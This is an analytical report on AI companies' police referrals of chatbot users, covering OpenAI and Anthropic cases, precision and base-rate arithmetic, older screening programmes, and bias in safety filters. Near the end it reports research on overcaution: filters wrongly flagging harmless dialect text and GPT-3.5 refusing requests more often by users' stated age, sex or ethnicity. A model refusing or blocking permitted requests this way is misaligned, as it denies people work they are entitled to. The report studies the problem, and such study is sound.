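Most referrals would still be correct under the looser criteria, but five in six of the additional ones would be wrong. That is five wrongful police visits for each correct one, so someone willing to accept ten should support the change, while someone willing to accept only three should oppose it. A company that reported only its overall precision would conceal the high error rate among the additional referrals.

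O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered it today. This offers limited reassurance because the letter came 16 days after the killings, when the attacker's account was already known, and criteria that flag one known attacker might also flag many other people. Hank Asher's list of 1,200 names after September 11 had the same weakness. OpenAI could check by applying its new criteria to every account it banned for violence in June 2025 and counting how many it would now refer, but O'Leary gave no such figure.

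In an emergency, Anthropic may share a user's information if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). The exception does not require the company to share information, or specify how likely the harm must be.

### More than 200 referrals

In the October 30, 2026 post that announced its new limits on answers about weapons, OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post also did not give the number of banned accounts or a way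 to check the referral total independently.

There is no figure for any earlier quarter either, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals. Even a rise could have other causes, such as more users or better software.

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Even if all 200 referrals were mistakes, the average user's chance of being wrongly referred that quarter was about 1 in 4.5 million.

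But the referral rate per user does not show how many of the 200 referrals were correct, and OpenAI has not published that number.

Knowing how many users were preparing attacks would narrow the possibilities. The next table assumes that OpenAI made exactly 200 referrals, each of a different person, and shows the best results it could have achieved.

| Attackers among users | Highest possible precision | Highest possible sensitivity |
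|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 2% |

If there were 50 attackers, at least 150 of the referrals must have been wrong. If there were 10,000, OpenAI would have missed 98% of them even if every referral was right. A company may therefore make few referrals because it is careful, because attackers are rare, or because it misses most of them.

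OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other about a farmer in Brazil. The farmer cannot be one of the 200, because the police in his state already had the case on June 16, before the third quarter began on July 1. His case can still illustrate what a referral can do, but excluding it leaves even less evidence about the referrals OpenAI counted.

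OpenAI publishes more about legal demands than about its referrals to police. In the second half of 2025, governments made 75 requests for the content of users' accounts, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one, perhaps because it had no matching account for some of the others. OpenAI could publish similar figures for referrals, including how many the police acted on and how many they closed. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 with anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to break down the referrals by country.

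### Cases that led to an arrest

The best-documented referral concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on USA Today. He described a plan to wait for her with flowers in her gym's parking lot, then shoot her and himself if she would not take him back, according to the arrest warrant cited in Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

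OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff, whose deputies went to check on the woman. She told them that he was volatile, jealous and controlling, and that she had broken up with him by phone because she feared his reaction. He had kept contacting her from app-generated numbers, and she had saved screenshots of his threats.

Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill, and unlawful use of a phone. In August he pleaded guilty to all three. The plea deal gave him eight years' probation and kept a felony conviction off his record.

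The plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but not whether he would have killed her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Both had obvious motives, the lawyer to defend his client and the client, who faced up to 25 years, to accept a deal that let him avoid prison. Still, the referral looks sound by the intent test, and it was worth making whatever he would have done next, because it led the police to a woman who really was being threatened.

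The Brazilian case is much less settled. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo asked ChatGPT about the effects of toxic substances. He wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and that the person refused because the boy was a child. He also wrote that he enjoyed seeing people suffer. Diniz (2026) reported these messages in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, for BBC News Brasil.

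OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities, and the case reached the state police on June 16. They arrested him three days later. According to the police, he had planned to kill his son by June 20.

He spent 54 days in custody. A court then released him because the police had taken too long to finish their investigation and prosecutors had still not filed a charge. It ordered him to wear an electronic tag and to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Neither the arrest nor the release shows whether he had a plan or was dangerous. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

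His message about offering someone money could be very informative if the police can check it. If they find that person, who then confirms the offer, they have evidence of preparation that doesn't depend on interpreting a chat. If the offer never happened, his messages look more like fantasy, though he could have invented that detail and meant the rest.

Rijo reports that the lawyer also argues OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida case makes this more plausible, because an officer who read the analyst's file said it also contained only the user's side of the conversation.

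Leaving out the chatbot's replies can change the meaning of the user's messages. "I would wait until he was asleep" sounds like a murder plan if the chatbot had asked how the user would kill someone, but like fiction if it had asked what the user's character would do next. The replies might also show that the chatbot suggested or encouraged the idea, or that the user ignored its repeated warnings, so omitting them could favor either side.

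The gap mattered less in the analyst's case because the police had the woman's account and his texts to her. The officer also thought the messages read like rehearsal and planning and were too specific to be venting. In the farmer's case, much more may depend on the chat itself.

Anthropic's referral of the woman in Florida rests on even less public evidence. She allegedly threatened to "shoot up" the sheriff's office early on a Saturday morning in September. The following night she told Claude that she had a new gun, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. A threat is more worrying when the person then claims to have obtained a weapon, so it is easy to see why a reviewer would have escalated it.

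But these are allegations from an arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case by early October. TechSpot reports that deputies detained her without incident and does not mention a gun. If she had one, that would still need to be weighed against the many gun owners in Florida who never attack anybody.

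Her explanation that she used Claude as a diary may also matter to the charge. Florida's law covers written threats made in a way that another person may view them. A court may have to decide whether that includes a message to a chatbot when the company's staff can read it. Neither ruling would settle what she intended, since a diary can contain a real plan, as Arthur Bremer's did.

### An account that OpenAI restored

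A California lawsuit may describe the opposite error. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a former boyfriend's delusions while he was stalking her. By August 2025, according to the suit, he believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were hunting him.

Doe's suit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her alleged stalker's account for "mass casualty weapons" and that the company deactivated it. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that a human reviewer then restored it. In November, Doe sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse and copied the San Francisco police and the FBI. The company called the situation "extremely serious and troubling", but she alleges that it never followed up.

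According to the suit, police arrested him in January 2026. Hoodline (2026) reports that the four felony charges included assault with a deadly weapon and making a bomb threat. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that a court found him unfit to stand trial and that he went free because of a procedural error. OpenAI has since suspended his accounts and says it is reviewing the filing. No court has ruled on Doe's claims against the company.

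If the account is accurate, the reviewer who restored access made a serious mistake about the man. It is less clear whether the reviewer was also wrong about the flag. The man was producing large amounts of supposedly scientific material, and a weapons classifier might have flagged some of it even though he wasn't building a weapon. The flag could then have been a false positive for CBRN weapons, even though he was dangerous in another way. A reviewer who checks only whether the software picked the right category could correctly dismiss such a flag and still leave someone in danger.

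Doe's notice should have prompted a new review. Doe knew the user, named a victim and described conduct outside the chat, and the reviewer in August presumably had none of this information.

### Has a company referred someone harmless?

No police force, court or AI company appears to have publicly acknowledged that a company referred a harmless user to the police. The closest case is that of the San Francisco man who named Anthropic's chief executive as his target and later said he had been joking.

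He wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon in August, and Anthropic notified the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The delay is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless staff did not read the messages until then. The company told officers that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams, but it refused to show them his messages. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic cited internal policy for the refusal.

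This left the police with Anthropic's description of a threat against Anthropic. The company had good reason to be nervous, since days later guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. But a frightened target is poorly placed to judge whether a remark was a joke, and officers who can't read the remark can do little to correct that judgment.

A spokesperson called the referral "our safeguards process working as intended". The process may have worked as intended, but that doesn't establish that the man was dangerous. He said he was joking, and he had not been arrested or charged by early September, but neither fact proves he was harmless. It would therefore be wrong to count his case as either a true positive or a false positive.

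The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that wrongful referrals are rare. In the worked example, 76% of referrals were correct when investigators brought in new facts. At that rate, about 48 of 200 referrals would be wrong, and plausibly none of those would reach a newspaper. Arrests leave records that reporters can find, but when officers visit someone, decide there is nothing to worry about and leave, they have no reason to announce it, and the person has a good reason to keep quiet.

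Some harmless people may never learn that a company referred them, because the police can check a name against their records and close the case without a visit. Others might complain in public, but their complaints need checking. For example, a supposed message from Claude telling a user that Anthropic had banned them and reported them to the authorities spread widely on X, but BleepingComputer reported that it was fake.

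### Judging a referral by what happened next

An arrest is not reliable evidence that a referral was correct, nor is the lack of any further event reliable evidence that it was wrong, because almost every outcome could follow from either kind of referral.

| What follows the referral | If the user was dangerous | If the user was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest and no attack | The police visit made the user give up | There was never a plan |
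| Arrest for a written threat | The threat was a step towards an attack | The words alone were the alleged crime |
| Release without charge | The police could not gather enough evidence in time | There was nothing to find |
| Guilty plea to making threats | The user had also meant to carry them out | The user made the threats in anger, with no plan to act |

The only outcome that confirms a referral was correct is an attack that happens despite it, which also means that the intervention failed. Outcome statistics can therefore favor the company with less accurate referrals. If one company refers 150 people who are preparing attacks and 50 who are not, and the police stop 90% of the attackers, 15 attacks follow. If a second company refers 200 harmless people, no attacks follow. The second company looks better by number of attacks, even though all of its referrals were false positives.

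The absence of violence after a referral doesn't prove that the referral prevented it. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that reporting the analyst "plausibly prevented harm". The qualifier is appropriate because, without the report, he might have killed the woman, gone on harassing her for months, or given up. Some benefit is fairly certain, since the police stopped harassment that was already happening. It would be much less certain for a user who had never contacted a victim.

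Arrest rates also depend on local law. If a threat typed into a chatbot is a crime in one place but not in another, the same referral may lead to an arrest only in the first. A company could therefore raise its apparent success rate by referring more people in places where the police can charge them for their words.

What the police find is better evidence of whether a referral was justified than whether they arrest or charge someone, provided that what they find existed before they arrived. A recently bought gun, a map of the target's route or a series of threatening texts would count in favor of the referral even if no charge followed. A thorough search that found no weapon, no contact with the target and no sign of preparation would count against it, even if prosecutors charged the person over the original message. Some cases would stay uncertain, because a person can plan violence without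 leaving any evidence. But counting these findings would measure precision far better than counting arrests, and the police already collect much of the information.

A decision to refer someone should also be judged by what the reviewers knew at the time. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a company can be right to refer someone who would probably never have attacked, if the possible harm is great enough.

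The Tumbler Ridge case would have been just as hard to judge if OpenAI had called the police. Suppose the company had contacted the RCMP in June 2025, officers had talked to the teenager and her family, and she had never attacked anyone. Any public record would describe a California company that sent police to the home of a teenager with mental health problems over what she had typed into a chatbot, and the referral would look like a false positive.

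## What have older screening programmes found?

In older screening programmes, usually well under half of reports concerned the problem the programme exists to find. AI companies publish no outcomes for their referrals, but there are figures for four older kinds of screening: Britain's Prevent scheme against terrorism, software that scans school accounts, automated reports of child sexual abuse images, and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The share of useful reports ranged from about 4% to 52%, depending on the programme and on what counted as useful. The people who assessed these reports often had information an AI company lacks, such as personal knowledge of the person or a known illegal file for comparison.

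### Prevent

Prevent tries to stop people from becoming terrorists, or supporting terrorism, before they commit a crime. Schools, hospitals, councils, prisons and other public bodies have had a legal duty to take part since 2015, and members of the public can also refer someone. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers assess each referral and decide whether to send it to a local panel called Channel. The panel, which can include police, teachers, social workers and mental health staff, may then offer mentoring, careers advice or other help. The person can refuse this help, and a referral does not create a criminal record.

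Prevent received 10,293 referrals of 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, the most since records began (Henrys, *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*). Panels discussed 2,159 of the referrals (ASIS International, *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*). The panels adopted 1,810 as cases, or 18% of all referrals (STV News, *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*).

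A fuller breakdown exists for the year to March 2025, in the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025).

| What happened | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police directed the person to other services | 4,363 | 50% |
| Police took no further action | 2,636 | 30% |
| A panel discussed the case but did not adopt it | 255 | 3% |
| A panel adopted the case | 1,472 | 17% |
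| Still open | 52 | 1% |

The 17% is not Prevent's precision, because panels adopt some cases only to find out whether the person is at risk. Some of the 1,472 may therefore never have been at risk. On the other hand, half of the referrals went to schools, health services, councils and similar bodies, presumably because somebody thought the person needed help with something other than terrorism.

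The 2,636 cases that needed no further action are also a mixture. *Counter-terrorism* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, described them as people "found to not be at risk of radicalisation". But the Home Office also puts people in this group if they already receive support through Prevent or pose too high a risk for Prevent to manage. Counting the whole group as false positives would therefore treat some high-risk people as harmless.

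The adoption rate was 7% a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a change in counting. The Home Office now records an adoption when the panel decides on it, but it used to wait until the person agreed to take part. In the year to March 2025, 767 people are known to have agreed, which is about 9% of referrals and the same as the average under the old method. An AI company could also double its apparent success rate by changing what it counts as a success, even if it referred the same people.

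Schools and colleges made 36% of the referrals that year and the police made 30%. Referrals from friends and family fell by 7%, while the total rose by 27%. More than half of the referrals concerned children, and 79% of those closed without going further, according to the Children's Commissioner, an official who speaks for children in England. At least 65% of the cases from schools and colleges went back to schools and colleges when the referral closed.

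Most of the people referred are young and male. In the year to March 2025, 89% were male, and about a third had a recorded mental health condition or neurodiversity, most often autism. In the year to September, 36% were aged 11 to 15, and 393 referrals concerned children aged 10 or under. Referrers or police identified no ideology in 56% of cases. Extreme right-wing views accounted for 20%, Islamist extremism for 8%, and a fascination with extreme violence or mass killings for 8%.

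In the year to March 2025, panels adopted 34% of right-wing referrals and 26% of Islamist ones, but only 7% of those without an ideology. The vaguest concerns were the least likely to lead to support. That is a bad sign for a company that starts to accept vaguer evidence, as OpenAI has, although OpenAI is looking for an imminent attack rather than susceptibility to terrorism.

Ethnicity was recorded for only 52% of the September referrals. Of those 5,315, 68% were white, 18% Asian and 8% black. By Henrys' figures, panels adopted about 23% of the white referrals, 17% of the Asian ones and 15% of the black ones. People may be referring Asian and black people on weaker evidence, but the gap could also be an artifact of the missing records. Prevent's critics disagree about the direction of any bias. Some say it stigmatizes Muslims and others say it is too soft on them, according to The Week's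 *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*.

### Three referrals before Southport

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old named Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England, and tried to murder eight other children and two adults. His schools had referred him to Prevent three times. Each time, police closed the case without sending it to a panel.

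The first referral came in December 2019, when he was 13. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) records that his previous school had excluded him over a knife, that he admitted taking one there ten times, and that he had looked up American school shootings during a computing lesson. Within days he went back to the old school and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick while carrying a knife. Prevent officers visited him, heard his explanation for the searches, and closed the case in January 2020.

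The second referral, in February 2021, concerned social media posts about Libya and its former ruler Gaddafi, according to Jarvis's *Southport perpetrator Prevent learning review*. The third came that April, after staff noticed a search for "London Bomb" on his screen during a lesson. Both times, the officer sought no information beyond the referral form. The cases closed after 16 and 14 days, respectively.

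The warning signs included searches on a monitored account, and the teachers who saw them reported them, but the failure came when the referrals were assessed. The learning review found that officers had given too much weight to the lack of a clear ideology, although guidance from June 2019 already covered people obsessed with mass violence. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry led by a retired judge, found that all three referrals should have gone to a panel. It also found that agencies kept passing the case to one another, and that none took responsibility for the danger he posed to others.

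Mahmood, the home secretary, told Parliament in *The Southport Inquiry* that officers had also judged the referrals one at a time when they should have seen a growing risk. An AI company is better equipped to avoid that mistake because software can combine messages from many months. But it can do so only across accounts it knows belong to the same person, and OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

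In the yearly statistics, referrals like Rudakubana's fall in the 80% that never reach a panel. Anyone who treated that whole group as false positives would have counted him as one three times, and the mistake would not have been clear until he attacked, more than three years after the last referral. A panel might not have stopped him, since Channel is voluntary and much can change in three years. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, examined another miss, the case of a man whose school had referred him years before he murdered the member of Parliament Sir David Amess.

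Referrals rose sharply after the Southport attack. *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Anderson linked the surge in early 2025 to publicity about the attack. Police now need a senior officer's approval to close a repeat referral. These are understandable reactions to a false negative, but they make more work for the people who have to identify the next attacker. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increases the risk that different areas will treat similar people differently. The auditors saw evidence that Prevent helps those who accept support, but said it is inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism.

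### Software that scans school accounts

Many American schools pay a company to scan what pupils write in their school accounts. One of the largest, Gaggle, looks for signs of self-harm, bullying, violence and nudity, and its staff check flagged material before they alert the school. This closely resembles chatbot monitoring, because in both cases software has to interpret free text from people who joke, exaggerate and write fiction.

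In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, of nearly 1,200 incidents that the Gaggle software had flagged over ten months. School officials had judged almost two thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 of those were false alarms about homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms.

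About a third of the incidents were therefore worth a school's attention. Most of those may not have involved violence, so the share that concerned a planned attack was probably much smaller. The records come from one district and list only the incidents that Gaggle flagged, so they don't show how many dangerous pupils it missed. Gaggle could not detect a pupil who planned an attack on a personal phone and a private account. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, reported in 2023 that there was little evidence of either benefits or harms from such software.

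Some errors had serious consequences. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked about killing Mexicans when a friend asked about her plans for Thursday. Her friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican. Police arrested her that morning. Officers strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother called the remark stupid but said the context made it clear that it wasn't a threat. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school should have treated it as a teachable moment, not a police matter.

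A Florida case is even closer to a referral by an AI company. A girl joked about school shootings in a private story on the messaging app Snapchat. The app's software detected the remark, and Snapchat told the FBI. Police arrested her at school within hours, before any teacher who knew her could ask what she meant.

School staff in Lawrence could dismiss hundreds of alerts because they knew the students and the essays they had assigned, but an AI company does not already know the user.

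There are also options besides dismissing or escalating an alert. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some may have saved a child's life and others may have traumatized a child who was in no danger, but the count alone doesn't show how many did either.

### Reports of child sexual abuse images

American law requires online companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports on to police around the world. The center received 20.5 million reports in 2024. Companies detect much of this material by hash-matching against images already confirmed to be illegal.

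Even so, the German Federal Criminal Police Office found that 99,375 of the 205,728 reports it received from the clearinghouse in 2024 (48%) were not criminally relevant under German law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. They confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The remaining 2,869 fell into neither group, so the share of Irish reports that were wrong could be from 11% to 80%, depending on how those are counted.

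A correct match may also be weak evidence that the person who shared the file meant harm. Facebook examined 150 accounts that it had reported in 2020 and early 2021, and estimated that more than 75% of the users had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared an illegal image out of outrage and others as a tasteless joke. Those reports were right by the rule test, since the files were illegal, but most of them were wrong by the intent test.

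The mistakes with the worst consequences involved new images, which had no fingerprint to match. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Kashmir Hill, New York Times, 2022) describes the case of Mark, a father in San Francisco. His son had a painful swelling in the genital area, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark's phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible abuse. Google reported him and closed his account, which held his email, family photographs and phone number. The police obtained his searches, messages and location history with a warrant, and the investigator concluded that he had committed no crime. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. Much the same happened to a father in Houston, whom the police also cleared.

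Both fathers had an innocent explanation that wasn't in the image, just as the facts that would clear a chatbot user are seldom in the chat. But the fathers could prove theirs with a medical record, while someone who has to prove that a violent remark was a joke usually has no such document.

Matching against known files also produces false negatives. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found more than 40 known abuse images on Twitter that its matching system should have caught. The company could fix that fault and confirm the fix by testing the system on the same files. A classifier for violent intent can't be tested this way because there is no equivalent list of known intentions.

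### Banks' suspicious activity reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Software raises an alert, and bank staff investigate it and either dismiss it or file a report, much as OpenAI's staff do with a flag.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, published a survey of 19 of them in 2018. Their software had produced about 16 million alerts in a year, and staff filed about 640,000 reports from those alerts, or 4%. Among the banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led an investigator to contact the bank.

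The figure from the institute, which wants lighter rules, probably understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search the Treasury's database without telling the bank. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, more than 70% said they had used banks' reports in their investigations in recent years. A report that nobody follows up today may help identify someone five years later. Reports about chatbot users could also become useful later, but the police would have to keep files on many people who had done nothing wrong.

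Banks also have a strong incentive to report when in doubt, because the authorities can fine them for failing to file a required report but rarely object to an unnecessary one.

The most important case that financial screening missed is probably the September 11 attacks. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found that no financial institution had filed a report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. They did not blame the banks, because the hijackers' deposits, withdrawals and transfers looked ordinary. A terrorist who asks a chatbot only ordinary questions would be just as hard to find.

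A bank starts with more reliable facts than an AI company does. It has to verify who its customers are, often knows their income, and can be certain that a transfer of money took place. A chatbot user may be anonymous apart from an email address, and may invent the events they describe.

### What the yields suggest about chatbots

| Reports | Share that proved useful | What "useful" means here |
|---|---|---|
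| Child abuse image reports, Germany | 52% | Criminally relevant under German law |
| Gaggle incidents, Lawrence | About a third | School officials saw a real issue |
| Child abuse image reports, Ireland | 20% | Police confirmed abuse material |
| Prevent referrals | 17–18% | A panel adopted the case |
| Banks' suspicious activity reports | 4% (median) | Investigators followed up with the bank |

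If OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 had been useful at the same rate as Prevent's, about 36 would have been useful. At the rate of the German reports, the figure would have been about 104. The true number could easily lie outside that range. None of these percentages measures how many people would have committed violence, and by that standard the yields of Prevent and Gaggle would be far lower.

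There is a good argument that OpenAI does better than Prevent. A teacher may refer a pupil to Prevent for merely seeming susceptible to extremism, while OpenAI requires an imminent and credible risk of harm. OpenAI also refers far fewer people. Prevent received referrals for roughly one in 6,000 people in England and Wales in a year. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would refer about one in 1.1 million weekly users, so it can choose only the most alarming cases.

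But most Prevent referrals come from people who have met the person they refer, and the police can make inquiries before a panel discusses the case. OpenAI has to judge from the chat and whatever else its staff can find. It also screens users worldwide, most of whom nobody had reason to worry about beforehand. These disadvantages might cancel out the benefit of a stricter threshold.

Still, it would be surprising if nearly all of OpenAI's referrals were right. German police find no crime in almost half of the reports they receive about images, which are much easier to judge than intentions. This is one more reason for police to treat a referral as grounds for inquiries, not as proof. After the Southport attack, they should be equally slow to conclude that a user is harmless because an earlier referral came to nothing.

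## Are some groups wrongly flagged more often than others?

Some groups are probably wrongly flagged more often than others, but nobody outside the AI companies can say which groups or by how much, because the companies do not publish flags, bans or referrals by group. Researchers have found that some safety filters and models block harmless text more often when it is in certain dialects of English or mentions certain religions or nationalities. Others miss more harmful text when it is in a dialect or a less familiar language. For people in a mental health crisis, the greater worry is that a referral will lead to a police visit, which is more dangerous for them than for most people.

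### Disparate impact in law

A rule or system has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more heavily than others without mentioning that group. The US Supreme Court brought the idea into American law in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company's hiring criteria excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and had little to do with job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, bars practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

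The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains how courts decide disparate-impact cases. The plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused a substantial difference between groups. The defendant can then justify the practice, but the plaintiff may still win by proving that a less discriminatory one would meet the same need. If this test applied to a chatbot company whose software wrongly flagged speakers of one dialect more often than other users, the company would argue that it needs the software to prevent attacks. The plaintiff would try to show that retrained software could catch as many attackers with fewer mistakes.

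A user probably could not bring a disparate-impact claim over race. The federal laws under which courts clearly accept these claims cover employment, housing and lending, not chatbot accounts. Disability claims may be different because the Americans with Disabilities Act bars criteria with a discriminatory effect in businesses open to the public, though courts disagree about whether an online service counts as one.

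Federal agencies have also largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it low priority. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine violates equal treatment because it pushes organizations to balance outcomes by race. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment law, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025).

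In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive its funding, which include many police forces. These organizations will no longer face disparate-impact investigations under those rules, but Title VII and some state laws still apply (McGuireWoods, 2025). In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. That opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, and workers can still sue (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026).

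### The same idea in numbers

Suppose two groups each contain 10 million harmless users, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the first group and 0.3% of the second. That is 10,000 people in the first group and 30,000 in the second.

A rule of thumb from employment law would miss this gap. Under EEOC regulations, a plaintiff generally has to show that one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate. If being selected means not being flagged, the two rates are 99.9% and 99.7%, which are too close to meet that test. When nearly everyone gets the good outcome, it makes more sense to compare how often each group gets the bad outcome.

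Later stages can widen the gap. The next table follows the earlier worked example, in which reviewers pass on 1% of wrongly flagged users and investigators refer 2% of those. The last column assumes that reviewers and investigators are also three times as likely to make a mistake about the second group.

| Harmless users | First group | Second group, biased software only | Second group, same bias at every stage |
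|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Referred to the police | 2 | 6 | 54 |

A threefold gap in flags becomes a 27-fold gap in referrals. But reviewers could also close the gap by recognizing the software's mistakes. If they passed on only 100 people from the second group, both groups would fare equally well from then on, but staff would still have read the chats of 20,000 more harmless people in the second group than in the first.

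### Equal precision or equal error rates

Software can have a higher false-positive rate for one group than another even when its flags are equally reliable for both. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true at once.

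The reason is an identity that links the false-positive rate to precision and the base rate. In a group of N people, of whom a share p is dangerous, the software makes N × p × sensitivity correct flags and N × (1 − p) × false-positive rate wrong ones. By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − precision) / precision. Putting these together gives

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

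If precision and sensitivity are the same for two groups but the base rate p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the software never flags a harmless person. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal precision and sensitivity, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times as high as the rate for white defendants.

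In the chatbot example, suppose the first group also contains 10 attackers and the second 30, and the software has a sensitivity of 90%. It then flags 9 attackers in the first group and 27 in the second, so about 0.09% of its flags are correct in each group. The company could truthfully say that a flagged person is equally likely to be an attacker in either group, even though a harmless person in the second group is three times as likely to be flagged. To equalize the false-positive rates at 0.1% without changing precision, the software would have to catch only 9 of the 30 attackers in the second group.

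But if each group contains 10 attackers, precision in the second group falls to 0.03%, and the software is worse for that group by both measures. Nobody knows how many attackers each group of chatbot users contains, so a company can't excuse a gap between groups by assuming their base rates differ. Base rates also matter less if the software flags people because it parses their grammar incorrectly, since better software could remove that error without missing more attackers.

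Using a stricter threshold for one race would create a different problem, because the company would be deliberately treating users differently by race. The Supreme Court ruled against an employer that threw out a promotion test because its results differed by race, after white candidates who had passed it sued.

### Dialect and stated identity

Most of the older evidence comes from studies of software that looks for abusive posts. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that such software was up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) traces part of the problem to the people who labeled the training examples. Labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its probable dialect.

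In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users and then made requests it might refuse. It was more likely to refuse requests for forbidden information when the biography described the user as younger, female or Asian American. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so this is evidence that the problem can occur, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT still has it.

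Newer tests give conflicting results about the direction of the bias. Kim, Choi and Kim (*Not Safe for All*, 2026) used a language model to rewrite thousands of image requests into five dialects and checked that the meaning stayed the same. One openly available filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was unchanged for Indian English and fell to 8% for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that altered the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialects themselves.

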